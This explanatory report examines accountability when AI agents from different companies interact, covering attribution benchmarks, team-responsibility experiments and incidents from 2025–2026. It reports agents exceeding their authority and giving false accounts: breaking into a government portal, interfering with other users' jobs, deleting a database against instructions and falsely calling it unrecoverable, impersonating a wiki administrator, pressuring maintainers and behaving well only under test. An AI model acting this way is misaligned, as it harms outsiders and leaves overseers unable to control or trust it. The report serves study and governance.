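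Under federated governance, the participants may write the rules together, or a third party such as a marketplace may set them. The participants' interests may match, as when several banks want to catch the same fraudsters, or conflict, as when a buyer and a seller negotiate a price. The kettle order is a case of federated governance because the marketplace's terms, though minimal, bind both companies.

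A company can move from one kind of governance to another without noticing. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation's own deployment decisions determine which kind applies to it. Yet they also warn that a system built to deal with human suppliers or customers changes once one of those people starts to use an agent. The supplier or customer makes that decision and does not have to announce it.

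The framework also simplifies the supply chain. In a footnote, it treats an AI vendor that runs the agent or its model as deploying that one agent jointly with its customer. The retailer, the software vendor and the AI laboratory therefore count as one side, although they are three companies with separate records and lawyers. The older work on many hands is a better guide to disputes among them.

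### What changes at a company's boundary

Reid and colleagues list nine risk factors that become important when agents deal with other organisations. A risk factor makes failure more likely, but a company can have several and still do well. Some of the nine concern how agents behave in large numbers, such as many of them reacting to the same signal at once. Three bear directly on accountability:

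- **Opacity.** Neither company can inspect the other's agent, and each company's logs and monitoring stop at its own edge.
- **Irreversibility.** Once an agent has made a binding commitment or handed over data, its company cannot undo this alone. It has to rely on the other side's cooperation, a dispute procedure or the courts, all of which are much slower than the agents.
- **Diverging meanings.** Both sides use the same word or form field but understand it differently.

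The $36,000 bill for the kettle order resulted from all three factors together. Diverging meanings caused the mismatch, opacity hid it from both companies, and irreversibility made it expensive. If the retailer could have cancelled the order on Friday, the companies could have resolved the mismatch with little more than a phone call and an apology.

### The kettle order and the four practices

The framework follows four governance practices that come under strain as agents deal with more distant parties. They are attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation.

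Attribution involves identifying both which agents caused an outcome and which principals they acted for. Reid and colleagues describe three ways in which tracing the cause can fail: the records may be incomplete, they may be complete but leave the decisive step hard to identify, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from a combination of reasonable actions. If the retailer had run both negotiating agents, its staff could have found the mismatch themselves. On the marketplace, they need the supplier's help, and even with it they would find no decisive mistake. On the open web, they might not know which company was behind the seller's agent.

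Authorisation means ensuring that an agent acts within a mandate from its principal. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that allows its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through a negotiation lasting several days, someone realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The cause lies entirely within the buyer's software, and the buyer could have prevented the mistake by having the agent check again before it committed. Only the remedy involves anyone else, because the practical way to get out of the deal is through the marketplace's dispute process.

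A last-minute check would not have helped the kettle buyer, because the permission system would have approved the supposed reservation a second time. If both agents had belonged to the retailer, a manager could have cancelled the order and put the stock back. If the seller had been an unknown one on the open web, there might have been no dispute process.

To oversee agents, people must be able to see what the agents are doing, understand it and step in. This is hard even inside one company, where reviewers who face a constant stream of requests grow tired and begin to approve them by reflex. When agents deal with other companies, even diligent reviewers can miss a wider problem because they see only their own company's dealings. Suppose thirty other customers of the marketplace made the same mistake with "authorised" that month. Each would see one strange order, and only the marketplace could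 see all thirty. In an open environment, nobody would be in a position to notice the pattern. Reid and colleagues add that agents there could drift into forms of communication that people cannot read, though they are exploring what might happen in such environments, not forecasting it.

Evaluation means establishing that agents are fit for purpose, both before deployment and during use. Agents that pass every test individually can still fail together, so it makes sense to test the whole system. A company that governs every agent can do this, at some expense. The retailer could only have tested its purchasing agent against a simulated supplier. Its engineers would naturally have given the simulation the retailer's own definition of "authorised", so the agent would have passed. A joint test with the real supplier might have exposed the mismatch, but a company cannot arrange one with a supplier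 its agent has not yet found. In an open environment, the range of possible counterparties is unlimited, and some may behave well only during tests.

The framework is a reasoned account of what can go wrong. Reid and colleagues say real-world data on agent failures is scarce, so the framework cannot show how often an order like this one happens, or whether opacity causes more trouble in practice than diverging meanings.

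### How much of this is new

Companies already share risks that none of them fully controls. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but Reid and colleagues note that it is routine because the International Civil Aviation Organization sets a framework that covers both. Firms that outsource payroll or warehousing also depend on people they do not employ. Many of the usual precautions also apply to AI agents. A company can investigate its suppliers, keep an audit trail, give each agent only the permissions it needs and prevent any single agent from both proposing and approving a payment.

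The three boundary risk factors also predate AI agents. Contractors do not show customers all their files, a lorryload of kettles has always been hard to recall, and merchants disputed the meaning of contracts long before they used software. A tired clerk at the retailer could have ticked "authorised" with the same outcome, and Holmström's result does not depend on AI agents.

One thing agents do change, according to Reid and colleagues, is the speed of events. A failure can spread through a group of agents faster than a person can intervene, which makes procedures that pass a problem from one manager to the next too slow. This problem appeared first in stock markets. Algorithmic trading was one suspected contributor to the Flash Crash of 2010, which temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off US share values. Exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Agents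 could bring similar speeds to ordinary purchases, where there may be no exchange to halt trading. Speed also removes some accidental safeguards. Two people negotiating over 2,000 kettles would probably have spoken on the phone, and one of them might have mentioned payment.

The use of identical copies is a bigger departure from how human organisations work. If a clerk misreads a form, the clerk at the next company may well read it correctly, but a vendor's agent is likely to make the same mistake for many of the vendor's customers. Using several vendors only partly solves this. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agents are closer to manufactured goods than to employees in this respect, since a design flaw in a kettle appears in every kettle of that model. This is fairly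 encouraging, because a vendor that knows about a flaw can correct every copy it controls. But the vendor has to find the flaw first, and each customer sees only the error in its own order.

Short-lived identities matter less than they may seem, at least where there are shared rules. Nobody can dismiss or sue an agent, and the copy that made a deal may have stopped running by the time anyone asks about it. But employees also leave their jobs, and their employer still has to deal with the contracts they signed. Similarly, a lasting company can answer for an agent if a record connects the two. The purchasing agent used the retailer's marketplace account, so the supplier knew whom to invoice.

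The comparison with employees fails in open environments, where there may be no such record. A dishonest party can cheat, abandon the agent's identity and return under a new one. People have long used shell companies in much the same way, but registering a company takes more time and money than starting another agent.

Aviation and outsourcing also allow more time to prepare than the kettle trade does. Regulators agree on their rules before the aeroplane takes off, and a firm can spend months choosing a payroll contractor. A purchasing agent might deal with dozens of new counterparties in a day, many of them for sums too small to justify involving a lawyer. Moral hazard is worst in these conditions because the parties are strangers, cannot see how careful the other side has been and may never deal with each other again.

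## Experiments on tracing fault and sharing responsibility among agents

Laboratory experiments can test parts of this theory, because researchers can give agents the same task dozens of times and record everything they do. Some measure how well software can find the agent that caused a failure. Others compare teams of agents with single agents, to see whether problems go unattended when several agents share the work. In almost all of these experiments, one research group controls every agent and holds every log, so the results apply more readily to a single well-organised company than to a dispute between a retailer and a supplier.

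### Finding the agent and the mistake

Given the log of a failed task, the best methods now identify the agent responsible about 70% of the time and the exact step about half the time. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 72.3% for agents and 52.7% for steps on Who&When, a test of 184 failures. Accuracy has risen quickly since *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test. That paper's best results were 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps, each from a different method.

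Zhang and colleagues took their failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents, which had tried to answer difficult questions by searching the web, reading files and running code. Three experts divided up the logs and named one agent, one step and a reason for each failure. The step had to be the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The experts discussed uncertain cases until all three agreed, then checked each other's labels. The work took about 84 hours, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial labels. Even a perfect score would therefore mean agreement with the experts' careful but negotiated opinion.

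DeFA uses a language model to map which steps in a log relied on which earlier ones. It flags steps that may have broken the task's requirements, traces where their information came from and what later steps did with it, and picks the decisive error. In one case, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings, and answered five instead of six. A web-browsing agent had retrieved a correct table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the next agent left that film out, and a later step repeated the wrong total. DeFA attributed the error to the agent that left out the film, as the experts had.

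Tracing fault is much harder in long logs. Of the 184 failures, 126 come from automatically assembled teams that took at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system whose logs run up to 130 steps. The method in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) did especially well on the short logs, and the one in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) did especially well on the Magentic-One logs. Deng and colleagues also tried a newer test, Who&When Pro, in which researchers planted the errors.

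| Test | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Zhang and colleagues' best scores | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, DeFA | 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When, short logs only | 125 | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One logs only | 58 | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When Pro, DeFA | 300 (89 for the agent score) | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The layout of a log can matter as much as the method used to trace the fault. Bakish and colleagues found that grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any evidence, raised Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy on the short logs from 20.6% to 48.4%. The newer Claude Opus 5 gained only about two percentage points, so layout may matter less as models improve.

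*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) focuses on handoffs, where one agent relies on another's output. Handoffs are the closest thing in the tests to a boundary between companies. The method checks that the receiving agent kept the meaning of what it received and didn't treat uncertain claims as established. Adding these checks to a map of which agents relied on which raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in each of the four groups of failures tested.

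This sort of check would probably have missed the problem with the kettle order. The supplier's agent received a "yes" and acted on it, so the handoff looks faithful to anyone who doesn't have both companies' manuals.

### Planted errors and single culprits

The 80% score on Who&When Pro is less impressive than it looks. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple word-based classifier that read one step at a time and could not compare it with the rest of the log. It found the planted error in 95% to 100% of cases from the two systems that record their agents' reasoning. GPT-4.1, which read whole logs, found 58.8% of the planted errors in one of those systems. Planted errors evidently leave traces in the wording that have little to do with why the task failed.

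On another test, which mixes planted and natural failures, a similar classifier was right about 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 scored 48.1% on the planted errors and 54.5% on the natural ones. None of this proves that DeFA relied on such traces, and the untrained models that Xu and Gao examined mostly did not rely on them. But the original Who&When scores are a safer guide to real disputes, because the agents in that test made their own mistakes.

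The tests also tend to treat each failure as the fault of one agent. Results are poor when a model must name every faulty agent in a conversation. Xu and Gao report that GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 20.7% of 600 conversations. With partial credit, it scored 50.0%, while blaming every agent in every conversation scored 49.2%.

Even when only one agent is to blame, identifying it depends on a prior decision about who should have caught the mistake. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest decisive error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for its own test, TraceElephant. It blames a later agent if that agent's job was to check the work and it missed a mistake it could have corrected. In the kettle order, the verdict under this rule would depend on whether the supplier had a duty to confirm large orders. That duty depends on contracts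 and trade custom, so it can't be determined from any log. Neither rule covers cases where every agent correctly followed its own side's instructions.

These methods are more reliable across many failures than in any single one. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault in the Magentic-One logs, even though they got many individual cases wrong. A vendor with thousands of logs could use them to find its weakest component. The small shop that lost its kettles has only one failure to trace, and a method that blames the wrong agent more than a quarter of the time would be of little help in court.

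### When some of the records are missing

Everyone who took these tests had a log covering all the agents, which companies in a dispute normally lack. Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence of how much this matters. They recorded 220 failures in full, including the instructions and messages each agent received, its replies, its use of tools and the design of the system. They then removed some of the records and asked the same software to find the fault again:

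| Records available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No record of what each agent received | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The software also had the correct answer to each task, which an investigator may not have. Chen and colleagues estimate that for at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from the agents' outputs alone.

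A company in a dispute would usually have less information than was available in the tests in the bottom row of the table, which still included every agent's output. The retailer has its own agent's log and the messages between the two sides, but not the intermediate steps of the supplier's agent. It also cannot rerun the supplier's agent, whereas Chen and colleagues could restart a system from a suspect step to see whether a correction would have made the task succeed. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. Laboratory scores therefore probably overstate what companies could achieve, though these experiments cannot show by how much.

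Missing records are less of a problem for identifying the agent at fault than for identifying the faulty step, and two companies arguing over a bill may only need to know whose agent it was. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a technique for working out which agent wrote each part of a shared text after someone has removed the names and logs. In groups of four to six agents, the technique assigned 82% to 87% of the text correctly. But the auditor needs a registry covering the agents involved, which rival companies would have to agree to set up. The technique also doesn't show whether a particular sentence was the mistake.

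### Safety problems that no agent takes on

A fault only needs tracing if nobody prevented it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents in a team prevent less harm than the same model working alone. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers. The task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

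The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between exceeding their budget and missing more cases, and the instructions described a missed case as fatal.

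Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the teams' software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot infer how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another job.

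The suspected cause was diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem for someone else. To measure it, another model read every transcript and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished software, discovered that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. The model also looked for agents that passed the problem on or explained it away. It was given the outcome of each run, which could have biased its judgement, but it had to support each finding with a quotation.

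Teams tested less, discovered less and fixed less. Once Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for those three behaviours, most of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task disappeared. They applied the same analysis to several ways of reorganising the team:

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Share of the gain explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
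|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (possibly chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. The written specification seems to have worked differently, by making each programmer more cautious about its own part. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either.

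The explanation is weaker for the news recommender, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. All the models came from one company. The agents had no money at stake, so the experiment did not test for moral hazard. They mostly kept to the jobs they had been given, which is what their users would normally want.

For a single company, the result supports Thompson's proposal to name overseers in advance, and it also shows that an overseer needs the power to change other people's work. The retailer could give one of its agents that power over its other agents, but it could not give any agent power over the supplier's files, and the supplier would be foolish to allow it.

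### One agent for each user

The teams in that study shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) more closely resembled relations between organisations, because it gave each user a separate agent and made the users compete for something scarce. It compared this arrangement with a single coordinator that served everyone. The experiments covered 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and usually 20 runs of each scenario.

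In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers had to get fixes through a queue before a software release. The clinic setting involved urgent patients and a full calendar, so someone had to move a routine appointment and rebook it. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, then Claude Sonnet 5, when the separate agents could send each other messages:

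| Setting | Measure | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Release queue | Value of completed fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |

The remaining setting was booking group meals and travel when one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

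Agents were more likely to stay idle in larger groups. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Lack of information explained only some of the failures. In the clinic, the facts about some patients arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 agents failed to book one of these patients properly, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases. Opus 5 agents that could not message each other did better in the clinic than those that could, apparently because both groups could already read shared patient notes.

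Adding a lead agent helped with the computing budget, but letting only a lead place the final order made almost no difference to the group bookings, because requests often reached the lead too late. Someone had sent the request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but it had entered that agent's working text before the order went through in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues changed the ordering system so that it refused an order until the agent had read its messages. In reruns of failed cases, Opus 5 agents honoured the request 73% of the time with this rule and 46% without it.

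This is the most useful result for dealings between companies, because no one has to take charge of everyone else's agents. A marketplace could impose a similar rule on all its members. In the kettle case, neither agent had explained what it meant by "authorised", so reading the messages would not have been enough. A better rule for that order would have required both sides to state whether it was ready for payment.

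The comparison with a coordinator has its own limits. A coordinator sees every user's request at once, so some of its advantage comes from better information. Competing firms would seldom share their plans with one agent. Paliskara and colleagues also chose conflicts that allowed sensible compromises, whereas a retailer and a supplier haggling over price cannot both get what they want.

### Agents that act against other people's users

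In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher total scores than other runs of the same scenario, so a company that looked only at the total might conclude that its agents were working well even if a user had lost a night's work.

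In the group bookings, at least one agent overrode the special request in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. Claude agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of their runs. The exact rate is uncertain because Claude Opus 5 identified those claims, including those in its own runs, and nobody compared its judgements with a human's. Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that the overrides or the unsupported claims caused the poor results.

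Other researchers have deliberately put agents under pressure. Srinivasan and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos*, a several-week exercise that Shapira and colleagues ran in a live laboratory in 2026. Agents complied with requests they had no authority to accept and took destructive actions on their own systems. Paliskara and colleagues mention research by Anthropic in which agents with incompatible goals readily escalated into a turf war. In a dispute over incidents like these, the agent's owner and the person who made the request could each blame the other, and an accurate log of the agent's steps would not be enough to establish who was responsible.

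### What an experiment across companies would need

A better test of accountability between organisations would give each side its own agents, instructions, records and budget. Participants should keep their profits and bear their losses, so they have a real reason to hide embarrassing evidence. Some failures should come from mismatched definitions or from a combination of reasonable actions, and investigators should be free to conclude that no single agent was at fault.

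A referee would hold the complete record and use it to mark the investigators' answers. The investigators would examine each failure several times: with one company's log, with whatever the other side chose to disclose, with records that a contract obliged it to produce, and with the complete record. Comparing the marks would show how much each kind of access helps. A parallel set of trials, with the same agents under one owner, would help separate the effect of the company boundary from the effect of having more agents.

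The experiment should measure success by whether the right culprit was found, whether anyone fixed the fault, how long the fix took and whether an injured outsider got a usable explanation. This would be expensive, since a single pass through 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios, with separate Opus 5 agents, processed about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Two companies that already trade with each other could start more cheaply by jointly evaluating a few past orders that went wrong, provided they let someone else see both sets of files.

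## Agents in use: surveys, disclosures and incidents across organisations

Few companies could supply past orders for such a test, because agents from different companies rarely deal with each other yet. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that supply agents. They found that organisations often had several agents but rarely set them up deliberately to work together. They had not yet seen anyone deliberately connect agents across several business functions, even inside a single company. When Pactum's agents negotiate for Walmart, they still deal with a person on the supplier's side. Orders like the one for the kettles, with an agent on each side, are therefore probably unusual.

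Most agents used in business either help employees or serve the public with little freedom to act. The first kind help write code, research a question or arrange meetings, and a person or a program can check the result. The second kind do things like extract information from submitted documents or answer customers' questions from a handbook. A few public-facing systems pass a question from one agent to a more specialised one, but usually only one agent is active at a time and it receives everything the first one had. That leaves little room for misunderstandings like the one over "authorised".

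This evidence is limited. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for the consultations, describe the result as a snapshot of a fast-moving market, and give no count of agents or transactions. The evidence casts doubt on any claim that accountability gaps between companies' agents are already widespread, but it does not show how rare they are.

Companies can now buy agents without having technical experts of their own, and some vendors send engineers to adapt an agent inside the customer's organisation. The laboratory, vendor and deployer in such a supply chain may therefore share responsibility for an agent, even if it never interacts with other agents.

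Members of the public also use general-purpose, highly autonomous agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes, which they can switch on without a risk department's approval. These agents have started to appear as "users" of companies' customer services.

### What developers disclose about their agents

A company that buys an agent depends heavily on what the agent's developer chooses to publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, recorded what developers disclosed about 30 prominent agents, including chat assistants, web-browsing agents and agents for business tasks. The researchers searched public documents and exchanged emails with developers.

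Developers published much more about what their agents could do than about how safe the agents were. The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had a system card, a document about testing and risks, that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model.

Most of the agents relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A retailer and a supplier could therefore buy agents from different vendors and still depend on the same laboratory. A few laboratories may also hold part of the evidence in many companies' disputes.

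The Index measures disclosure, so a developer with a blank entry may have tested its agent thoroughly without publishing the results. The sample covers well-known products as of the end of 2025, and less prominent vendors may well publish less. Still, a manager at the retailer trying to compare purchasing agents on safety would have found little public information.

### Five incidents and who answered for them

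The table describes five incidents from 2025 and 2026. The last, at Replit, contrasts with the others because it involved little more than a vendor and its customer.

| Incident | Who built and deployed the agent | Who suffered | Who noticed, and who told whom | Main records | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI did both | Services Australia, a government agency | OpenAI noticed in a later review and emailed the agency in September | OpenAI's logs, the agency's investigation | OpenAI, at a parliamentary inquiry |
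| Fitness class, 2026 | Builder unnamed; a member of the public used it | Someone who lost a place | Unclear | Presumably the booking system and the agent's log | Unclear |
| Drift chat agent, August 2025 | Salesloft built it; its business customers deployed it | Hundreds of those customers, and people in their records | Salesloft and Salesforce warned customers within weeks | Logs of data requests at Salesforce | Salesloft, and customers who apologised to their own customers |
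| Open-source maintainer, February 2026 | An unknown person ran it on OpenClaw | Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer | Shambaugh noticed at once and published an account | Public posts and code history | Nobody at first, then an anonymous operator |
| Replit database, July 2025 | Replit built it; Jason Lemkin, a software investor, used it | Lemkin | Lemkin noticed and complained publicly | Lemkin's conversation with the agent, a recoverable database | Replit's chief executive |

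### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried to obtain non-public data from an Australian health institute. When that failed, it broke into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament at a senator's request, to trace what followed. The later dates come from OpenAI's statement and news reports.

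| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
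| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials find out | 92 |
| 23 September | The Prime Minister discloses the breach at the United Nations | 96 |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology | 101 |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive appears before a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |

OpenAI had no internal record of the incident for more than half of the time between the breach and the email. It found the breach through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then took at least 29 days to tell the agency, and sent the message to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia found it in a daily check about 36 hours later. The government was responsible for some of the delay, since the news took nine days to get from that inbox to the Prime Minister's office.

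In the email, OpenAI explained that its model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had seen patient-level records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

Attribution was easy because OpenAI had built the model, run the agent and kept the logs. But Services Australia seems not to have noticed the intrusion on its own, since its staff needed several days to confirm that the vulnerability was real. If OpenAI had not reviewed its own records, the agency might never have known to question anyone about it.

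Once the government knew, the case came fairly close to accountability as Bovens defined it. OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the model was for internal use and did not have the same safeguards as its public products. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach came to light.

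The company also faced a forum, an Australian inquiry into the breaches. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney and described new measures to prevent a repeat, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend. The consequences have been largely political so far. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

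Few victims have a parliament's support. The small shop in the kettle case could not summon an executive from another continent or get a minister to publish the emails. It would have to persuade each company to explain its actions voluntarily.

### Other incidents during training and testing

AI laboratories' experiments affected several other outsiders in 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department did not process any of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

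Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months, most of which passed before Anthropic knew what had happened. OpenAI was slow both to find the Medicare breach and to report it.

Moody (2026) describes a third case on the website Techdirt, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. They also created an account with the administrator's username, except that one letter was replaced by a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Anyone who checked the edit history could easily have blamed the administrator. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the incident many months before it was made public.

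*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) attributes the recent testing failures at leading laboratories to faulty testing environments, and argues that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. If this is right, the incidents are poor evidence that existing standards are wrong to treat the single company as their unit. One company could have stopped each incident by keeping its agents off the open internet. The boundary between organisations mattered afterwards, because the police and the wiki's administrator had no contract with the laboratory and no access to its logs.

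### A place in a fitness class

Of the five incidents, the fitness-class one most resembles the kettle order, but very little is known about it. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, an Australian asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else.

Losing a place in a fitness class is a small harm, but it shows how an affected outsider can be left with almost no evidence of what happened. The person who lost the place might have seen only a cancelled booking, which looks much the same whether an agent, a receptionist or a software bug caused it. The gym could check its system's records, but it would need the user or the agent's provider to explain why the agent acted as it did. The user had asked for a place but may not have asked the agent to break in to get it. Axios notes that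 several parties, from the model's maker to the user, may share responsibility for harm from an agent. Working out each party's share would hardly be worth the effort for a single class.

### Stolen access to hundreds of companies

The Drift incident involved far more organisations, yet investigators explained it fairly quickly. Drift is a chat agent that talks to visitors on a company's website. It can send information from these chats to the company's customer records at Salesforce, a large business software firm. The connection depends on an access token, a digital key that lets one service use another without a password.

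In August 2025, thieves used tokens stolen from Salesloft, Drift's owner, to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers said the thefts took place between 8 and 18 August and potentially affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. A later investigation by Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, found that the intruders had been inside Salesloft's code repositories between March and June.

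The internet company Cloudflare, one of the customers, learned on 23 August that it was affected, investigated, and published a detailed account on 2 September. The thieves had copied text from its customers' support requests, some of which contained passwords or other secrets. Cloudflare apologised rather than directing all complaints to Salesloft, on the grounds that it was responsible for the tools it had chosen.

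Of the five cases, this is the best evidence that accountability can work across many organisations. Salesforce had records from all the affected accounts and could shut off the connection for all of them. Companies also have long experience of reporting data theft, and contracts and privacy laws often require it. A marketplace could play a similar role for purchasing agents if it kept good records and could suspend a faulty agent.

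The comparison is limited because the language model did not malfunction. Human thieves used the access that companies had granted to the agent, so investigators were looking for a familiar kind of culprit. They did not have to explain why a model had produced a particular answer or decide which of two definitions was correct. Customers could have given Drift less access, but they still had no way to prevent the theft, because they could not have seen an intruder in Salesloft's code.

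### An agent without a known operator

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular free tool for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the code. Shambaugh rejected it because the project wanted human contributors for that kind of task. The agent then researched him and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and of trying to protect his own position.

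The public record of what the agent had done was nearly complete, and included the proposed code, the rejection and the attack. But nobody knew who was running the agent, so Shambaugh could not ask that person to stop it or explain its instructions. OpenClaw, the software it used, is free and runs on people's own computers, so there was no obvious company with a list of users. The operator eventually came forward anonymously and denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh.

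In Shambaugh's case, the faulty step was clear but the agent's principal was unknown. Investigators of agent teams normally have the opposite problem, because they know who owns the agents but struggle to find the faulty step. A reliable way to connect an agent with a person or company would have helped more here than any method for analysing logs.

Another incident involving a maintainer shows how much it helps to know who operates an agent. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute about its own tests. In the worst episode, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented online personas to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. This agent behaved considerably worse than MJ Rathbun, but its operator, the institute, could establish what had happened, publish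 an account and answer for it.

### The deleted database at Replit

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software from ordinary instructions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build a business application and had told it not to make any more changes. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he restored it himself.

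It was soon clear who should answer for the deletion. Lemkin knew whose product he was using and had the whole conversation in front of him. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and announced a stricter separation between test and live databases. A vendor that controls the product can make such a change for all its customers at once.

The agent's mistake was at least as serious as those in the other cases. It ignored a direct instruction, destroyed data and gave false information about the damage. But the harm was easier to correct because it stayed within one commercial relationship. If the deleted data had included another company's confirmed orders, restoring the old database might have left the two firms with conflicting records of their agreement.

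### The US practices for reporting incidents

The US government responded over a few days in October 2026. Hoefer writes that the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose incidents immediately and act quickly to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for laboratories to alert the government. The next day, three agencies published ten voluntary practices.

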